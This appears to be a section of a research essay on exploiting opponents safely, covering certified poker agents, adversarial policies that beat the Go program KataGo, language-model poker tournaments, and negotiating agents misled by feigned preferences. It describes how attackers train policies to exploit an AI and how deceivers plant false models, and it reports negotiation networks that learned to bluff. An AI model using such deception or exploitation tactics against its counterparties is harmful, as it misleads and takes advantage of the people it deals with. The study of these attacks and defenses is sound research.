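A60 was a failed attempt at an aggressive program, and CFR5 beat it comfortably. But all six best responses to other programs lost to A60, so a strategy that closely fits one opponent can lose even to a very weak one. The restricted response to A60 won about a quarter as much from A60 as the best response did, but more than six times as much as CFR5 did. Against S1399, a strong program with few weaknesses, the restricted response won almost as much as the best response.

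Averaged over all eight opponents, the best responses scored between −148 and 3, the restricted responses scored between 43 and 78, and CFR5 scored 56. Three of the seven restricted responses did slightly worse than CFR5 overall. An agent that plays a restricted response loses little if it misidentifies its opponent, but it still has to identify the opponent correctly to earn much more than equilibrium play would.

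Lowering p slightly below 1 can make an agent much less exploitable for a small loss of profit. Johanson gives two examples, lowering p from 1 to 0.99 against PsOpti4 and from 1 to 0.95 against A80. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested lower values of p in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough for a computer to solve. Their agent built its model during play, over 800 hands against each of six opponents.

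| p | Average gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability, chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 roughly doubled the gain and quadrupled the exploitability. The best value of p depends on the opponent. With a perfect model of one player who called far too often, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against a player close to equilibrium, a safe strategy could win almost nothing. Yet a full best response to that player was the most exploitable strategy on Li and Huang's graph, at about 3 chips a hand. When an opponent barely departs from equilibrium, many actions earn nearly the same, and a best response will go to an extreme for a tiny advantage.

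### When the model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how the opponent behaves, at least in the part of play that follows the model. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) examines what happens when the agent has to estimate this behavior. The opponent was an overly aggressive program modeled on one called Orange, which could lose at most 28 millibets a game to any strategy in the simplified version of poker. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable, because it fit the response more closely to the errors in the model.

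The choice of games to watch also mattered. A million games of the program playing against itself were useless, because it never entered many of the situations that an exploiting opponent would create. In those situations, the model simply predicted that the program would call. To get usable data, the researchers had the program play against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises at random. An agent in a real match can't arrange for its opponent to play a million hands against Probe, and a deceptive opponent would have good reason to steer the agent away from situations that would expose the deception.

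Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, lets p vary by situation. In the modified game, the opponent must follow the model closely where the agent has seen it act many times, and is almost free where the agent has seen little. This deals well with a shortage of evidence, but a deceiver can supply as much evidence as the agent needs. Forty consistent rounds of bait make the model look reliable in exactly the situations where the opponent intends to change its behavior, which leaves the limit on exploitability as the agent's only protection.

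Adaptive play with restricted responses can nevertheless work against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues gave an agent four restricted responses and let it learn which one to use during a 1,000-hand match. Against two programs from independent developers, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar agent with four best responses performed poorly against the same two programs, because an agent loses much more when it tries out the wrong best response than when it tries out the wrong restricted response.

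### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that accepts an exploitability of 0.1 in every round can lose 0.1 each time. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, under which the agent's expected winnings over the whole match must be at least what equilibrium play would guarantee, whatever the opponent does. The agent can still exploit the opponent, but it can risk only winnings that the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

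Ganzfried and Sandholm call these winnings gifts. An opponent makes a gift when it plays something that does worse than the value of the game against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero. In each round, it may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most k, and it picks the one that earns the most against its model of the opponent. It then updates the balance:

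new k = old k + u(σ, a) − v,

where σ is the mix of moves the agent used, a is what the opponent actually did, and v is the value of the game. A strategy with exploitability k can lower the balance by at most k, so the balance never falls below zero. Since the balance equals the agent's total expected winnings above the value of the game, these never fall below zero either.

In plain rock-paper-scissors, this rule forbids all exploitation. The agent must start with the equilibrium mix, which earns zero against every move, so the balance never rises. Ganzfried and Sun's advice to play more paper against an opponent who always plays rock is unsafe by this standard, because the opponent could play scissors in the next round, before losing anything.

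Now suppose the opponent has a fourth move, a blank, which loses half a point to whatever the agent plays. No sensible player would use it, but a careless one might. If the opponent plays it, the agent's equilibrium mix earns half a point, which the agent can then risk. Suppose the agent also believes, from earlier matches, that this opponent favors rock.

| Round | Balance before | Agent's mix (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent plays | Agent's expected result | Balance after |
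|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Blank | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | Rock | +0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0, 1, 0 | Rock | +1 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1/3, 7/12, 1/12 | Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

If the opponent really likes rock, the agent wins a point a round from round 3 onward. In the table, however, the opponent played the blank and the two rocks as bait. From round 4, it wins back everything it gave away, and then the agent returns to equilibrium play and the opponent can win no more. Both end up with nothing, though the agent would have kept the half point from round 1 if it had played the equilibrium mix throughout. An agent that takes the bait can therefore lose the points it was given, but never more.

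A deceiver also can't get around the limit by waiting for a more important round, because the balance is measured in points. If round 6 counted ten times as much as the others, an agent with a balance of 0.25 could play only a mix with an exploitability of up to 0.025 at ordinary stakes. This blocks two-phase manipulation in which the deceiver saves its betrayal for the largest stakes.

When deciding how much it can safely risk, the agent must count its expected winnings, which exclude luck. Suppose it counted actual winnings instead. In the first round of plain rock-paper-scissors, it plays the equilibrium mix and wins, ties or loses with equal probability. If it wins, the rule lets it risk that point by playing all paper in the second round, and an opponent who knows the rule plays scissors and wins the point back. If it ties or loses, it plays the equilibrium mix again, so its expected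 total stays at 0 or −1. Over the two rounds, it loses a third of a point on average, although it never risked more than it had won.

Gifts are harder to count in poker because players often don't see each other's cards. If the opponent folds, the agent can't tell whether the opponent gave up a good hand or a hopeless one. To stay safe, the agent has to assume that the opponent held whichever cards would make that play the smallest mistake, so it leaves many real gifts out of the balance.

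### Certifying each strategy before playing it

The system that Li and Huang published in July 2026 combines a restricted response with a limit on risk, and is the only one of three recent poker systems that comes with a guarantee. It starts each match with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation. It treats an unusual frequency as real only after a running statistical test has clearly separated it from equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest departure that fits the data. At six points during an 800-hand match, it computes restricted responses for one or more values of p and calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each. It plays a response only if that figure, which Li and Huang call a certificate, is no more than 0.15 chips a hand.

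Calculating the certificate doesn't involve the opponent model, so a deceiver who has planted a completely false model can make the agent choose an unprofitable strategy, but not one that loses more than 0.15 a hand on average. Li and Huang compared the system with several alternatives against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em.

| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
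| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Full best response, but only after test hands prove a profit | 0.034 | No limit |

Li and Huang emphasize that their system earned 6.2 times as much as the method in the last row. The comparison with a fixed p of 0.5 is more informative, because that much simpler method earned over 90% as much as their system and happened to stay within the same exploitability limit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using a restricted response at all. The certificate adds assurance, since nothing in the simpler method keeps exploitability within the limit. With p fixed at 0.7, exploitability exceeded the limit by 65%.

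Li and Huang tested the system against an opponent that played badly enough to lure the agent away from equilibrium, then switched to the best response to whatever the agent was playing. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 chips in 800 hands. The same system without a limit lost 1.25 chips a hand, or about 1,000 in total. A second opponent recalculated its best response every time the agent changed strategy, and the agent's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips. A third played equilibrium poker for 400 hands before starting to make mistakes. The agent noticed the mistakes too late to profit from them, but it didn't lose chips because of the delay.

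The guarantee allows worse outcomes than these results. At 0.15 chips a hand, an ideal opponent could take up to 120 chips over 800 hands, even if it had given nothing away first. With Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance, such losses would stop once the gifts had run out. A designer could combine the two methods by setting the limit for each hand from the current balance, but the agent would then never risk anything against an opponent that makes no gifts.

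This kind of safety greatly reduces profit. The certified system captured only 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge would have won, and it profited from 13 of the 24 opponents. Twelve of the opponents made small mistakes everywhere but no obvious blunders. The agent needs around 1,000 observations to confirm that such a player takes an action 28% of the time when equilibrium play calls for 10%, but 800 hands yield only 40 to 155 observations of each kind of situation. With a version of the test better suited to long matches, the agent responded to 1 of these 12 opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

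An agent can miss even a glaring mistake by its opponent if the mistake comes up rarely. Li and Huang built three opponents for a larger version of Leduc, each of which made gross errors in one uncommon situation. A player who knew about the errors could have won at least 1.3 chips a hand. The certified system won nothing because it never encountered the situation often enough to detect them.

### Two systems that learn to exploit

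The other two systems learn to exploit opponents through training and have no built-in limit on risk. StratFormer, which Caen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, also plays Leduc. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it reads the record of play along with running counts of the opponent's folds, calls and raises. It first learns to play equilibrium poker and predict what opponents will do, then learns to move toward the best response. If a perfect player could win at least 0.4 big blinds (a standard betting unit) a hand from the training opponent, the training target is the pure best response. For stronger opponents, the target includes some equilibrium play, and that share rises with the opponent's strength to a maximum of 35%.

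Caen and colleagues report that StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play would have against 12 opponents it had not faced in training. The gain reached 0.821 against the most reckless opponent. StratFormer did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play against an equilibrium player, and 0.171 worse against a player who called somewhat too often. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much against that player, who rarely folded. StratFormer had been trained to predict opponents' actions, so this suggests that an agent can predict an opponent fairly well and still choose the wrong reply.

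*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, May 2026) builds on AlphaHoldem, a program that learned to play poker well by playing against copies of itself but treats each hand as if it were the first. The new program adds a transformer that reads the complete record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against strong versions of itself, older and weaker versions, and deliberately flawed players, such as one that almost always raises.

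In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 from a different set it had never played. When Murgoci and colleagues gave the same trained program no record of earlier hands, the figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its profit therefore came from adapting during the match, and the rest came from a style of play that does well against weak players in general. The gains can't be compared directly across the three systems, because each team chose its own opponents and some of AlphaExploitem's were extremely weak.

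Neither team measured how much a perfect opponent could win from its agent. Both had the agent play against an equilibrium strategy and found that the agent lost little, which is much weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper also breaks even against the equilibrium mix, yet it loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors. An equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponent's mistakes, so a good result against it does not show how the agent would fare against a player who does.

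Neither team tested a deliberate switch of strategy. Caen and colleagues leave opponents that change during a match for future work. Murgoci and colleagues, using an even simpler game called Kuhn poker, included one player that alternates between raising wildly and folding everything, but it switches every 50 hands and does not look for ways to exploit the agent. StratFormer's training is especially concerning because it rewards the largest departures from equilibrium against the opponents that look weakest. A deceiver could imitate a reckless player long enough to draw out those departures and then exploit them, though nobody has measured how much that would earn.

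### Beyond games that a computer can solve

The guarantees in this area depend on calculating the value of the game and the most an opponent could win against a given strategy. The main version of Leduc that Li and Huang used has 288 decision situations, and computing one restricted response took about 7 seconds. In the larger version, with 780 situations, it took 35 seconds. Full Texas hold'em is far too large for this approach, so Johanson and colleagues could guarantee their limit of 100 millibets only in a simplified version of the game. An opponent who can see distinctions that the simplified version ignores might win more.

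The later *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) relaxes the need for an exact equilibrium. Its standard, called prime-safe, measures the agent's balance from the worst-case payoff of its own starting strategy instead of the true value of the game. Suppose an agent starts rock-paper-scissors with 35% rock, 35% paper and 30% scissors. The worst opponent, who always plays paper, wins 0.05 a round from it, so the agent's floor is −0.05. If the opponent plays rock, the agent expects +0.05, which is 0.10 above the floor, and it may risk that amount later. This makes exploitation possible even in plain rock-paper-scissors, where the stricter rule forbids it, but the lower floor allows an expected loss of up to 5 points over 100 rounds. The agent also still needs to know its worst-case payoff, which can be hard to calculate in a large game.

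A harder problem is that most commercial dealings are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that hurts the agent most also earns the most, so it makes sense to prepare for it. In a negotiation, the counterparty could do the most damage by refusing every offer, but it would usually hurt itself as well. An agent that guards against this unlikely behavior may turn down good deals.

An agent could still apply the balance rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, it can guarantee itself 1 a round by always defecting, so it would measure its balance relative to that amount. Cooperating risks a payoff of 0, which is 1 less than the guaranteed amount, so the rule forbids it when the balance is zero. If the other player cooperates first, the agent gets 5 for defecting and adds 4 to its balance, which lets it cooperate for four rounds even if the other player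 defects in all of them. But two agents that both follow this rule would each wait for the other to cooperate first, so both would defect forever.

The concept of safe equilibrium also applies to general-sum games. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) describes it as a balance between assuming that the other players are rational and assuming that the worst will happen. Each player chooses the strategy that does best if the others play their equilibrium strategies with a certain probability and otherwise do whatever would hurt that player most. This resembles a restricted response, with equilibrium behavior in place of the opponent model.

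In stag hunt, for example, suppose that two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each, one who hunts it alone gets 0, and one who hunts a hare always gets 3. If an agent expects its partner to join the stag hunt but puts probability q on the worst case, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 4 × (1 − q). The agent should therefore hunt the stag when q is below one quarter and the hare otherwise. Unlike the balance rule, this lets the agent take the first step toward cooperation, but it gives up the guaranteed minimum payoff, since an agent that hunts the stag may get nothing. The result also depends entirely on q, which the designer has to choose in advance. If the agent instead estimated q from its partner's behavior, a deceiver could lower the estimate by cooperating for a while.

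## Is an agent that does not adapt any safer?

The surest way to keep a deceiver from teaching an agent something false is to stop the agent from learning about its counterparties. Such an agent follows a fixed policy. It responds to the cards, the board or the offer in front of it in the same way, whoever the opponent is and whatever happened in earlier games. A deceiver who deliberately loses forty rounds to mislead the agent does not change how it plays. But an opponent can study a fixed policy for as long as it likes beforehand, and any weakness it finds will still be there in the next game.

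### How a superhuman Go program loses to weak players

Go is a favorable case for a fixed policy. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human and learned by playing against itself. In a two-player zero-sum game like Go, an idealized form of such self-play converges to an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo is nonetheless highly exploitable.

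The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see which moves it favored, but could not inspect the network's weights. Anyone who can obtain a copy of a program has this much access. The attacker started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

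The first attacker needed 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. KataGo would pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

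They trained another attacker against the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and it found a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revises this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

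This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Searching ahead helped KataGo only a little. When the unpatched program examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

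Yet human amateurs beat both attackers, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take turns going first, so that the value of the game is zero. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo means that its exploitability is at least 0.946. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of an agent that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors.

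A counterparty can still steer an agent that ignores history into situations it handles badly. KataGo keeps no record of its opponents, so they can't build a false reputation with it, but their moves can help produce board positions that it misjudges.

Keeping the policy secret may not help much either. The cyclic attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should not beat a superhuman program at all. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the attack from game records and used it unaided to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones.

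### Repairs that stop only known attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of its 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

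Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own, which by then had been running much longer. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained until it could handle the current attacker, and the attacker then trained until it beat the new KataGo or used up its computing budget. The third changed the type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large groups, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which lacks the same built-in bias toward local patterns.

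| Defense | New attack | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, with many stones under threat | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
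| Vision transformer | Cyclic, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker needed only 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the arms race used less than 5%.

The defenses did make attacks harder. That 81% fell to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, another account of the experiments, adds that the cyclic attacker with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games at 65,536 positions per move. But every defended program still lost regularly to some attacker, even when it searched enough positions that it should have played at least as well as top humans.

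Known attacks were easy to stop. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, given a moderate amount of search. The defense did not carry over to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, although people find all of these about equally easy to defend against. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations that an agent handles badly, though an attacker could use such a tool too.

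Later research outside Go had similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested attacks in the video game StarCraft II and tried a defense called PATROL, which trains the victim to balance resistance to attack against performance at its task. The defense collapsed when the attackers retrained and the density of attackers changed. In Go, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. According to Tseng and colleagues, this made the program more robust to cyclic positions, but it remained vulnerable.

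Tseng and colleagues also propose defenses that update the program while an attacker is still learning how to beat it, which would turn KataGo back into an adaptive agent. The proposal makes sense because a fixed program that loses to a trick once will keep losing to it, while even a crude adaptive program could detect that it keeps losing large rings.

### Why equilibrium play protects only in two-player zero-sum games

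KataGo is vulnerable because it only approximates an equilibrium, and in some positions the approximation is terrible. A true equilibrium policy for Go would be safe without looking at the opponent's history. Suppose the agent plays its equilibrium strategy σ\*, and the opponent switches from its own equilibrium strategy τ\* to some other strategy τ. Then

opponent's payoff from (σ\*, τ) ≤ opponent's payoff from (σ\*, τ\*),

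because no player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's payoff is the opponent's with the sign reversed, so

agent's payoff from (σ\*, τ) ≥ agent's payoff from (σ\*, τ\*).

The first inequality holds in every game, but the second requires two players with exactly opposed interests. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting the stag together is an equilibrium that gives each player 4. If the partner hunts a hare instead, it gets 3 and the agent gets nothing. The partner loses 1 point by switching and the agent loses 4, so a spiteful or merely nervous partner can do the agent a lot of harm while losing little itself.

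The guarantee fails with three players, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and any player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, because every choice earns zero on average against two random players. But if the other two both always choose heads, an agent that keeps choosing at random differs from them in half the rounds and loses 1 point a round on average. Neither of the others could have gained by switching alone, but by switching together they each gain half a point a round on average.

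An agent that noticed the pattern would also choose heads and lose nothing, so the agent here is exploitable because it does not learn. The pair could then trap the agent that did learn by switching to tails together. If they shared a secret list of random choices, they could take 1 point a round from any agent, adaptive or not.

In many realistic settings, nobody can calculate an equilibrium. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models compete at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which eight players with secret roles talk and vote each other out. They judged an exact equilibrium for Werewolf impossible to compute in practice. They had one model play all eight roles in hundreds of games to check whether the rules were fair.

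Equilibrium methods can still work well without a guarantee. Pluribus, a program built on them, reached superhuman strength at multiplayer poker. But its opponents were also competing with each other, and a marketplace agent's opponents may not be if several sellers run copies of the same software.

### Language models at the poker table

In two-player poker, a model can approximate equilibrium play or adapt to exploit the many weak opponents, so the game should show whether language models gain by adapting. For the *Game Arena* poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose ten leading models as of February 2026. Every pair played 20,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, 900,000 in total. Play was divided into episodes of 100 hands, and each model saw the full record of the current episode, including both players' cards from every finished hand. Each pair played every set of deals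 twice, swapping seats to reduce the effect of luck. The models were prompted to play equilibrium poker by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Raised when opening the betting | Folded to an opening raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 92% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 87% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 95% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 88% | 23% |
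| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 89% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 72% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 53% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model to come out ahead against all nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost more than it would have by folding every hand, which would lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. Even so, it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that folded most often to an opening raise. A player who raises with almost anything wins many small pots from opponents who fold too much.

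The Gemini models could see from the revealed cards that GPT-5 mini was raising with weak hands, so a good adaptive player should have started to call more. The Gemini models may have done so too little or too late. We can't tell from the published frequencies, which are averages over all opponents and all stages of an episode.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set out to evaluate how well models adapt, but neither their main results nor their appendices compare early hands with late ones, or play with and without the history. GPT-5.2 may have won the tournament by reading its opponents or just by playing better poker. When Murgoci and colleagues removed the history from their poker program, its profit fell by about half. A similar test here would help distinguish the two explanations.

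The tournament did not test deception either. All ten models received the same instructions, and none was told to plant a false pattern. Showing both players' cards also made opponents easier to read than usual. A model could tell whether an opponent that kept folding had been dealt bad cards or was playing timidly, but not whether the timid play was meant to mislead.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) examined more directly whether what models infer about their opponents changes how they play. Seven models played at one table for 50 sessions of 20 hands. Each model appeared to the others under a fixed alias, such as "Player 4", and could rewrite a private notebook about them after every hand.

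In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 held an ace and a queen when Grok 4 raised to 300 chips. Claude had noted in earlier sessions that this player "folds to 4-bets", meaning that it gives up when someone re-raises heavily. Claude raised to 700, Grok folded, and Claude went on to win the decisive pot of its most profitable session. The note about Grok clearly influenced the bet. A deceiver in Grok's seat could have planted such a note by folding to re-raises in small pots, then waited for a large pot and a very strong hand to exploit it.

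The overall scores are weaker evidence of how much the models adapted. Grok 4 had the best score for reading opponents, 0.46 out of 1. Half of this score measures how much a model's mix of actions differs between opponents, and the other half is a rating by other language models of what the model wrote about its opponents. The first half is hard to raise. An agent that folds 70%, calls 20% and raises 10% of the time against one player, but 50%, 25% and 25% against another, would get only about 0.04 out of 1 for that difference. Most of Grok's score therefore probably reflects how well it described its opponents rather than how much it changed its play.

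A separate score for adaptability varied by no more than 0.024 across the seven models, so it couldn't distinguish them. Singla and colleagues also compared sessions with and without notes carried over from an earlier tournament. None of the three models tested showed a statistically significant difference, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which sessions had the notes.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tests two newer models, and the older Claude Opus 4.6, against GTOWizard, a much stronger opponent that plays close to equilibrium. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4. Li and colleagues then added software that analyzes each situation, retrieves relevant advice from a library written by expert players, and limits the model to reasonable actions. The losses fell to 5.7, 8.7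 and 8.0 respectively.

Some of the errors models make with an ordinary prompt are unrelated to their opponents. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen that had missed the board completely. For a model that makes such mistakes, following a sound fixed strategy more accurately may help more than reading opponents better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may have narrowed the gap. The results also do not show that GTOWizard is safe from an attacker trained against it, because the language models were only trying to play well.

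### What a fixed policy gives up

An agent that ignores history loses the most when cooperation depends on past behavior. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its counterparty has no reason to cooperate, because nothing the counterparty does now will affect how the agent treats it later. The agent's best response is to defect too, which earns it 1 point a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. In zero-sum games, the agent gives up the extra profit from weak opponents, some of which it could have taken at limited risk.

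An agent that does not adapt is immune to false reputations and extortion, but an opponent that prepares in advance can still exploit it. Suppose a purchasing agent always accepts any price up to $100 after the seller has refused twice. A seller who discovers this, perhaps by bargaining with a copy, can refuse twice and ask for $100 every time. The seller makes no concessions to build trust, and the same plan works against every customer who uses that agent. Someone deceiving adaptive agents usually has to make new concessions to each victim.

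Few policies stay fixed forever. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training in February 2024, but the May version still lost to another attack that used a ring of stones. KataGo was therefore adapting to its opponents, but over months, and an attacker could play unlimited games against each version.

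## How are language-model negotiators misled?

A negotiating agent has to work out what its counterparty wants, because two parties usually gain most when each gives way on whatever matters less to it. The agent rarely gets a truthful list of priorities, so it relies on what the counterparty asks for first, what it gives up easily and what it refuses to give up. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a negotiator that interprets the other side's behavioral signals, uses an optimization program to find good offers, and chooses among them with tactics based on tit-for-tat, answering concessions with concessions. A counterparty that understands this can pretend to give up something it never wanted and get a concession in return.

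### Paying for a concession that cost nothing

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller negotiate over price and delivery date. The lowest price under discussion is worth 6 points to the agent, the highest is worth 6 points to the seller, and any price in between splits the 6 points between them. Early delivery is worth 4 points to the agent. The seller has the goods in stock, so the date doesn't matter to the seller.

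Suppose a language-model agent wants early delivery from a seller that doesn't care when it delivers. If the seller says so, only the price is in dispute. The agent gets early delivery, they meet halfway on price, and the agent scores 7 points to the seller's 3. A deceptive seller demands a high price and late delivery for several rounds, then agrees to early delivery in return for the full price. If the agent accepts, the seller scores 6 points and the agent 4. The seller can do this without saying anything false, because its offers alone suggest that early delivery is a sacrifice.

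| Deal | Agent | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Early delivery, price halfway | 7 | 3 |
| Early delivery, highest price | 4 | 6 |
| Early delivery, agent gets a sixth of the price range | 5 | 5 |
| Late delivery, lowest price | 6 | 0 |

The bluff can backfire if the agent takes the feigned preference seriously and offers to wait for the goods in exchange for the lowest price. That offer would leave the seller with nothing, and the seller would then have to back out of a deal it had seemed to want. The seller therefore needs some idea of the agent's priorities before it starts bluffing, which gives the agent a good reason not to volunteer them.

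Whether the trick works also depends on how the agent judges a deal. It works on an agent that splits each disputed item and gives something in return for each concession. An agent that compares each side's total and aims for 5 points each would ask for early delivery and a sixth of the price range whether or not the seller had pretended to care about the date, because the seller gives up late delivery in either case. But to compare totals, the agent has to know how much the price matters to the seller, and the seller can misrepresent that too.

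A seller can fake a minimum price in much the same way, without ever stating one, by making each concession smaller than the last. If it lowers its price from $100 to $90, then to $85 and $83, its minimum seems to be just above $80, although the goods may have cost it $50.

Small neural networks learned to feign interest years before today's language models. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner through conversation. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and neither got anything without a deal. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Some then practiced against a fixed copy of the imitating network and learned from the points they won. The strongest version also drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five possible continuations of each,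 and sent the candidate with the best average result.

Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which their models showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a compromise, although nobody had programmed them to bluff. In the conversation they print, two hats were worth 5 points each to the model, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. The model first offered its human partner only the ball. When the partner refused, it asked for just the hats and offered everything else. The partner agreed and got 6 points, while the model got 10. If they had taken one hat each, the partner could have had 8 and the model 5.

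The partner might have accepted the second offer even if it had come first, so one conversation doesn't show that the bluff worked. Overall, hard bargaining did not raise the score against people. The strongest version reached a deal with the imitating network 94% of the time and beat it 8.3 points to 4.2. With people, it reached a deal only 57% of the time and averaged 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.7 that the imitating network had earned against them. Like the students who refused to cooperate with an extortionate program, many people preferred getting nothing to giving in.

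### Agents that read preferences well and use them badly

A feigned preference can mislead an agent only if the agent infers preferences and then acts on them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examined both steps. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, played both sides of a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and color. Each side had private, randomly drawn weights for how much each term mattered to it. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other cared about. Each condition had 100 trials. On the scale in the table, 0 is as good for a side as walking away and 1 is its ideal contract.

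| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
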